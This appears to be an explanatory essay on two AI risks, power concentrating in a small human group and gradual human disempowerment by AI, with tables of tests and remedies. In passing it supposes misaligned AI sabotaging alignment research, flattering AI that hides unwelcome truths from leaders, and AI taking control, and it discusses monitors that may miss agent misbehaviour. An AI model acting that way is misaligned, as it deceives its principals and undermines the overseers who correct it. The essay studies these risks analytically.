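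The leaders in this story don't stop it, because there are hundreds of them and none expects it to kill them. Some hate each other too much to make a deal that would help both, as in Davidson's examples of Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia and Ukraine. They also can't check each other's promises. Before one country's AI can certify that another's will keep an agreement, it has to inspect the other AI's code and training data. The second country refuses, because nobody has certified the inspecting AI, which might pass on the country's secrets.

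Davidson's argument needs many parties because an agreement is harder to maintain as more parties join it. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, and one cheat is enough to ruin it, then an agreement among four has an 81 per cent chance of holding. Among 20 parties the chance is 36 per cent, and among 100 it is less than 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and real agreements can survive a few cheats.

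He doubts that mild misalignment would last long enough for this. Millions of AIs, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could spend years researching the problem. Either they would be aligned enough to fix it, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the usual risk from power-seeking AI. He concedes that alignment might keep getting harder as AI becomes more intelligent, and that even this much research might then fail to solve it.

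His second attempt assumes that alignment is solved. In it, companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer to hear that they are right and because truthful AI sometimes makes the companies look bad. The companies won't admit this even to themselves, so their own owners and staff use the flattering version. Governments want AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. When disaster approaches, no adviser warns anyone with influence. The few people who insisted on the truth own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and lose every vote.

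Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doesn't think it very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. A company could also keep truthful systems for its own use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the first step. (Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the Kulveit paper.) The study searched 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. Some users had the AI write whole romantic messages and sent them word for word, and a few later regretted it. Severe problems were rare, and the most common, a serious risk of distorted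 beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of approving ratings than average.

This supports the idea that people can like advice that weakens them, and that a company that trains its AI on customers' ratings might produce more of it. It is much weaker evidence about presidents, who have intelligence services and rivals to tell them when they are wrong. But powerful people have always had good advice available. One of Kulveit's colleagues asked Davidson why political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. He pointed to what the AI researcher Steve Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom", the idea that AI that gives unwise people what they want will not make them wise.

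Another co-author described a leader who understands the advice perfectly and still gives up power. The leader might accept a deal that makes him rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which the AI takes complete control. This could happen without anyone deceiving him or the AI breaking the deal. If enough people took that deal, those who cared about the longer term would have to compete with them and might be forced to accept it too. He also expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so people would choose the unsafe kind even if they knew how to build the safe kind. He notes that leaders who agree to cooperate must then agree on how to split the gains, and that there is no obviously correct way to split them.

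Davidson deliberately left the stage in which a small elite takes over out of his strongest case, because he thought including it would make it hard to explain how the elite then lost power. This is awkward for the two-stage argument, which includes that stage. If premise 3 comes true, fewer people have to agree, so drift and competition become less likely to disempower everyone, and premise 4 has to rely more on misaligned AI or on a ruler's own choice.

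### A comfortable period that ends

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant, with nearly all goods and services getting cheaper and better. He pictures people living in luxury apartments, perhaps for a long time, while the machine economy grows around them. They would have little influence, but nobody would have much reason to take anything else from them.

The danger comes after enough doublings, when some basic resource runs short. Duvenaud doesn't know which one, but suggests land or energy. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would roughly equal that sunlight after thirteen doublings, which would take 130 years if it doubled every ten years, or 26 years if it doubled every two. Long before then, the land under a family's garden could be worth far more as a site for solar panels or computers.

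Duvenaud imagines a family, or perhaps a hundred people, on one acre whose energy could support millions of virtual beings that many voters find more sympathetic. Someone might then call their garden criminally decadent. He thinks this kind of argument is familiar, because people already defend property taxes for pushing older couples out of houses that younger families could use. The family could lose its acre to a tax it couldn't pay, even if it owned the land outright.

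Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought humans would have made a deal with AI long before then. He argued that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so AI could leave it to people and expand elsewhere. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. Monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city might be safe if one government decided to protect the forest. But if thousands of households each wanted a slightly larger plot, there would always be someone living next to the last trees who wanted to clear them. Duvenaud expects AI to make lasting worldwide agreements easier, but he also expects human influence to shrink in the meantime, so the outcome depends heavily on which happens first.

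The small group would face this test later than any in Davidson's notes, and it would be harder to pass. Owners with a few thousand mansions would take up very little of the Earth, and they could presumably outbid everyone else for a long time. They would be at risk only if the systems that ran the economy no longer had to accept their claims. Duvenaud admits that he can't conclusively explain why humans would fail to keep some small income forever. He expects gradual disempowerment to take away some of humans' power, and a faster loss of control, such as a takeover or a coup, to take away the rest.

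### A prime minister and an owner who approve everything

Suppose a prime minister governs a rich country with the help of AI systems that make 50,000 decisions a day. They refer the 40 most important to her. In a ten-hour day she has 15 minutes for each, and she approves them all. The systems come from a company whose founder holds 60 per cent of the votes. His own AI proposes where to build, what to sell and which system to train next, and he approves everything too. The country is doing well and so are the company's profits, but do these two people still hold power?

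The small group's approval of an AI's proposals doesn't show whether they still hold power. A prime minister might approve every proposal because the AI understands perfectly what she wants, or because she can't realistically refuse. Telling these apart requires finding out what happens when she wants something different from what the AI proposes.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain, and then reliably achieve them. They think this requires four things: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of observing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose aims are compatible with those of the whole. Applying these requirements to the prime minister suggests facts that an outsider could check.

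| Requirement | She probably still rules if | She probably doesn't if |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | She keeps rural hospitals open against the system's advice, and they stay open | The closures come back under another name until she signs |
| Observing, deciding and acting | Auditors with their own data sometimes find the system's reports wrong | Everything she reads comes from the system or from people who rely on it |
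| Enough capacity | Another supplier or trained staff could run the ministries for some months | Switching the system off would stop pensions and electricity |
| Compatible aims | The systems obey lawful orders that make their own ministry smaller | They obey only when an order suits the ministry |

Auditors could also slip in a few proposals that plainly contradict what she has said she wants. If she signs nine out of ten of them, requiring her signature gives her little control over what is approved.

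The test for the founder is slightly different. Suppose he decides that the company should stop selling AI companions for children, which bring in a fifth of its profits, only because he finds them distasteful. If the sales stop and he still controls the company five years later, his power is more than nominal. If the sales stop but a rival uses the money he gave up to buy the chips his company needed, he could direct the company but still couldn't get what he wanted. That would be evidence for Kulveit's view of competition, even though the founder's AI obeyed him throughout.

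Premise 4 is true only if no human anywhere in the system could pass these tests. Many prime ministers would fail some of them today, because they sign papers they haven't read, written by career officials. But Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a prime minister may lack control that her officials or the voters still have. If the prime minister were a figurehead but a committee of engineers could still redirect the AI, that would be an example of premise 3.

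### What the answer depends on

Davidson and Kulveit could agree on every test in the table and still expect different results, because they assume different things about the AI, the competition and the law.

If "aligned" means that the prime minister's AI serves her considered interests and tells her unwelcome truths, she will learn that she is losing influence while she can still do something about it. If it means that the AI follows instructions and keeps her satisfied, she may fail every test and still feel well served. Most of Davidson's confidence depends on the first meaning, but people might not build or buy that kind of AI, even if everyone knows how to make it.

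The number of rivals matters almost as much, and uncomfortably, having fewer of them makes power easier to keep. A single world ruler would have no competitor to pressure her to move quickly. She could take a year over each decision and would lose power only through misaligned AI or by giving it away. Twenty companies in several hostile blocs would have far more trouble holding back, but then power would never have been so concentrated. Two hostile states fall in between. Their leaders are few enough to meet in one room, but each may fear that the other will gain a permanent lead before the next meeting.

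Of his assumptions, Davidson defends ownership least. He argues from capital that people would keep receiving the income, and he may well be right. But the beneficiary of a family trust can receive a large income without being able to tell the trustees what to do, and George III received a yearly payment too. For the small group to keep its power, an owner's instructions would still have to change what the machines did, even when obeying them was expensive.

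## How to tell the two dangers apart, and where their remedies conflict

An owner who still controls her machines can look the same from outside as one who only collects the income from them, because in both cases AI does more of the work and most people earn less from working. Many of the figures people quote as warnings are therefore consistent with either danger.

When a statistic shows a change, it helps to ask who could reverse it. If only a few executives or officials could, power has passed to a small group. If even they could do so only by switching off AI they can't manage without, power is passing to AI. If voters could still reverse the change by electing someone else, neither has happened yet.

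| What people might observe | Which danger it fits |
|---|---|
| Workers receive a smaller share of national income | Either |
| AI does more of the work in companies and ministries | Either |
| A few firms own most of the computing power, and their leaders can redirect it at will | Small group |
| A government replaces soldiers with machines that answer to one person | Small group |
| Leaders order an AI-run service to change, and it doesn't | Loss to AI |
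| AI systems own property, or spend money that no person could stop them spending | Loss to AI |

### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the United States. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the 49.6 per cent figure to the Commerce Department and reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

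In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate series for businesses outside farming, the labour share was 53.0 per cent in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two figures differ because they cover different parts of the economy, so comparing one with an earlier value of the other would be misleading.

The labour share of income began falling long before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share in nonfarm business peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960. Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent, so at least nine of the thirteen points lost since the peak had gone by about 2010, more than a decade before chatbots came into wide use. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 53.0 per cent in the third, but quarterly figures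 move for many reasons.

Even if AI had clearly caused a fall in the labour share, the fall would not show who gained. Suppose workers receive 40 per cent of income in each of two countries. In one, pension funds that cover every citizen own the companies, and in the other a thousand families do. The labour share is identical, but only the second country has a problem with concentration. Because the labour share measures income and not influence, it would also be the same if AI systems ran the companies and the thousand families only collected the dividends. A falling labour share may still weaken workers politically, since governments and employers come to depend on them less.

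### How few firms lead

Counting the developers of leading AI is a more direct check on concentration. By country, the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This count gives a modest research model the same weight as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so it probably makes the top of the field look less concentrated than it is. But grouping models by country can also make control look more concentrated than it is, because many of the American models come from companies that compete fiercely with each other.

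Revenue gives some idea of who can pay for the largest systems. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. You and Bye write that both companies are growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever has.

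These figures show that customers pay two firms a great deal of money. They don't show how much the firms keep after paying for chips and data centres, or how much they raise from investors, who may want a say in return. Nor do they show how hard it would be for customers to leave. A better measure of concentration would be the share of the world's AI computing power that the five largest owners could redirect by board decision. Another would be the number of months a hospital or tax office would need to switch suppliers.

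### How much work AI directs

The best-known figure for the other danger comes from Anthropic itself, which said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power.

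The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise, while at level 5 no person takes part. Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

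Claude was therefore judging Claude, which is a reason for caution. A share of work is also a poor measure of its importance. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

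The 26 per cent figure is also at least as consistent with power passing to a small group as with loss of control to AI. A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research needs fewer of the researchers who could object, resign or talk to a journalist. Anthropic's leaders would become more powerful if the share rose to 80 per cent and they could still stop any project they liked. But even if the share stayed at 26 per cent, some power would already have passed to AI if nobody still at the company could understand that part of the work.

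Anthropic's figures on oversight are more relevant to this question. In August its AI agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 that seem most serious. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Either way, machines already do most of the supervising, because even the flagged records are too many for people to read.

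Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures. They would track AI's share of national income as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. They would also track how complex laws have become, as a clue to whether people can still follow them, although tax law was already very complex long before AI. These measures would not be enough without a record of what happens when people overrule AI. A ministry could publish how often its officials overrule its AI, and whether the official's decision is still in force a year later.

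### One person's reliance and a society's loss of control

People delegate to AI outside the laboratories too. In more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, somebody delegated a consequential task, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). A person can delegate a great deal and take it all back a week later, so each of these conversations does not necessarily add to humanity's loss of control.

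*Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues' January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, looked for a more worrying kind of reliance, which could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, as when someone who uses satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars.

The 1.5 million conversations took place on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard with only four levels, because rating a severe case as moderate would count as a success.

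| What the study found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

If an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. Software made up about 40 per cent of all use, but less than 1 per cent of conversations about it carried such a risk.

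Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. They could not establish why it rose. New models came out around June, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. People who had adopted a false belief gave positive ratings more often than average, while people who had acted against their values gave them less often. This suggests that people are more likely to notice when they regret sending a message than when they have adopted a false belief.

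The study covers only Claude and looks at each conversation separately. Its figures for actual harm are probably too low because they omit anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never mentioned it. The automatic ratings also contain errors in both directions.

Better data of this sort still could not show whether society was losing control. Sharma and colleagues note that the gradual loss Kulveit describes could happen with or without much of the personal kind. A well-informed woman might never let an AI write her letters and might know exactly what she values. But if AI has taken over her profession and her government no longer needs her taxes, she has very little influence, even if every conversation she has with an AI gets a perfect score. Her neighbour asks a chatbot whether to leave his husband and does whatever it advises. He may be making a terrible mistake, but he and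 millions like him can still vote out a government that lets AI run the courts.

Personal reliance on AI starts to matter for society when it sways many people in the same direction at once. Suppose 40 per cent of voters use one assistant, and its slightly slanted answers move one in fifty of them from one party to the other. That changes only 0.8 per cent of all votes, but it is enough to reverse a result of 50.5 to 49.5. Probably none of the conversations would have looked severe. If the company's owners had ordered the slant, a small group would have gained power. If the slant had arisen during training without anyone intending it, the election would have been decided by an influence that no person chose.

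Competition for work is another link between the two dangers. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams that let AI make the value judgements work faster and win, more and more of what companies and newspapers produce will reflect judgements that no person made.

### What each remedy protects against

Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Remedies against a small group taking power are easier to describe, because people have used constitutions to try to prevent that for centuries.

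| Remedy | Against a small group | Against gradual loss to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access to powerful AI | Helps, because others can resist | May hurt, because more rivals feel pressure to delegate |
| Several people must approve major actions | Helps if they are independent | Helps only if they don't all rely on the same AI |
| AI that obeys the law before its operator | Helps unless the group controls the law | Helps if people still write and interpret the law |
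| Limits on delegation | Little help, and enforcement may strengthen the state | Helps while rivals accept the same limits |
| Decisions that only people may make | Little help if those people are few | Helps if they can really refuse |

Requiring several people's approval helps because enough of them are unlikely to go along with an illegal order. Suppose a board of seven must approve any large use of military AI, and five votes are enough. If each member independently has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an illegal order, the chance that five or more do so is about 0.5 per cent. But if all seven rely on a briefing from the same AI, and the briefing has a 20 per cent chance of misleading them all, the protection is no better than one person's judgement. The board also can't check thousands of decisions a day, so somebody has to choose which ones it reviews, and it would be unwise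 to leave that choice to the AI.

If an AI puts the law above its operator's orders, someone has to decide what the law requires, and this is the design's weak point. If the AI decides, it might misread a vague statute and block an elected minister's lawful policy. Power would then have moved from the minister to the AI, or to whoever trained it. A sensible version would let the AI refuse but send the dispute to a human court, with judges who could settle it without asking the same AI.

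Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on delegation to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each limit means forgoing some benefit, and the larger that benefit, the more reason people have to get round the limit. If only some countries accept limits, the strongest economies could end up being the ones whose people have the least influence. Enforcement also creates a risk, because a government has to know how companies use AI internally to stop them delegating too much, and a future dictator could exploit that knowledge.

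Reserving decisions for people can still leave power with a small group. A law that only a human may order an attack keeps that decision from AI, but it would allow one general to have sole command of ten thousand drones.

### Many developers or few

The remedies conflict most over how many organisations should build the most capable AI. Having more rivals makes it easier to check a would-be dictator, but it also adds to the pressure to delegate to AI and makes it harder to agree on restraint. When Davidson argues against his own view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he lists the checks and balances within democracies as one obstacle to agreement, though these also protect citizens from a small group taking power.

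Invented figures can show the trade-off. Suppose the head of each leading project has a 10 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and each rival has a 50 per cent chance of stopping any attempt. Suppose also that the projects jointly promise not to hand dangerous decisions to AI. As in the earlier example, each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the promise, and one cheat can ruin the agreement.

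| Leading projects | Chance that somebody seizes power | Chance that the agreement fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No agreement needed |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% |
| 20 | Almost none | 64% |

A second project barely reduces the risk of a power grab, because it adds a rival but also another person who might try. With four projects the risk halves, but the agreement is already shaky. If each head were three times as likely to try, the risk would be 30 per cent with one project and 14 per cent with four, so four would look much more attractive. The more people distrust leaders relative to agreements, the more projects they will therefore want. The figures also assume that rivals are equally strong and never conspire, and either assumption could easily be wrong.

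Stronger agreements would ease the conflict, but the strongest could bring about the outcome they are meant to prevent. Davidson suggests that a really binding commitment between hostile countries might require handing full military power to AI, so that neither side could back out. Neither country would then have to fear the other's generals, because AI would be in command.

A partial solution is to have few builders but divide control over them. A single international project could need approval from several governments for each major step, and its inspectors could report to each government rather than to the project's director. This would limit competition without putting one person in command. The arrangement would still be vulnerable if the governments stopped employing people who could understand the inspectors' reports.

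Ownership can also spread without adding competitors. If every citizen held shares in the three leading AI companies, there would still be only three companies racing each other. Giving every citizen and business their own powerful AI system is different, because each business would then have to decide how much to delegate to it while under pressure from rivals.

### Money that people must invest

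Davidson proposes spreading ownership by having the state tax AI and give everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and spend only the returns each year, ideally with a strong custom against touching the rest. People would then have an income that did not depend on the government deciding to pay them again. This answers a problem Kulveit and colleagues raise about redistribution: if everybody depends on the state for money, the state gains power over them.

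However, spending all the returns would slowly shrink people's share of the economy. Suppose a household receives $200,000 and earns 12 per cent a year on it, while the economy's total wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. The household can spend $24,000 every year forever, but its stake stays at $200,000. After 25 years, total wealth is nearly eleven times as large, and the household's share of it has fallen by more than 90 per cent. The household would still live comfortably, but it would have lost most of its influence as an owner.

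To keep its share, the household could spend only the difference between the return and the growth rate, which is 2 per cent, or $4,000 in the first year. It would reinvest the other $20,000. The $4,000 would then grow by 10 per cent a year and pass $24,000 after about nineteen years. A better rule would mean spending less at first, so people would need some other income in the meantime, when many were losing their wages.

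In a 2025 reply to Davidson's notes, one respondent pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, because of rules that partly exist to protect small investors. Davidson thought this favoured concentration among the people who were allowed to invest. The compulsory savings scheme would therefore miss much of the growth unless it opened the most profitable companies to everyone.

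Another respondent asked who would count as a person. If each new person brings a payment, somebody may try to manufacture claimants, and the respondent imagined barely viable frozen embryos with AI minds legally attached. Davidson replied that it would be very cheap to support everybody now alive and let each have up to eight children, with stricter limits later. That may be affordable, but it would give the state a great deal of power over who may have children, even though the policy is meant to protect people from such power.

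The scheme protects best against a small group taking power if the shares carry votes and people use them. If everyone left the voting to the same fund manager, that manager would become very powerful. If everyone left it to an AI adviser, AI would choose the companies' directors, even though millions of people legally owned the companies.

### Remedies that help with both

Keeping a second supplier and trained reserve staff helps against both dangers. A tax office that has them can switch off an AI that stops following instructions, and the AI's owner can't pressure the government by threatening to withdraw the service. These reserves cost money every year and produce nothing visible, so governments would be tempted to cut them. Regularly running the office for a week without its main system would show whether the reserves could do the work.

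Independent inspection is useful for the same reason. Inspectors who can examine an AI's training may find a hidden loyalty to the company's founder, and also that the whole company follows a decision no one there can explain. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can verify safety practices, report incidents and track its published measurements. That is a good start, but a company that invites inspectors can usually limit what they see or publish. A legal right of entry would be more dependable if the inspectors answered to more than one branch of government.

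Honest AI advice would protect both voters and rulers. Davidson thinks many problems of oversight could ease if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight and warn a nurse that one clause would cut her pension. But she would then depend on AI to protect her from the risks of depending on AI. And if one company supplied everyone's AI, it would know more about the electorate than any political party does.

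The way companies train AI now may not produce such an adviser. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which developers use to predict which answers people will like, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. The researchers propose training on how people fare over a longer period instead of on what pleases them immediately, and having assistants check in with users periodically about how much they rely on the assistant.

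Slowing down could help too. Amodei has called for coordination on the pace of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic expects its measurements to change if that happens. More time would let courts train experts and let citizens decide who owns what. But a slowdown that the leading companies designed for themselves could also preserve their lead by making it illegal for anyone else to catch up. Whether it protected the public from both the companies and their AI would depend on who could inspect them and who could change the terms of the slowdown.
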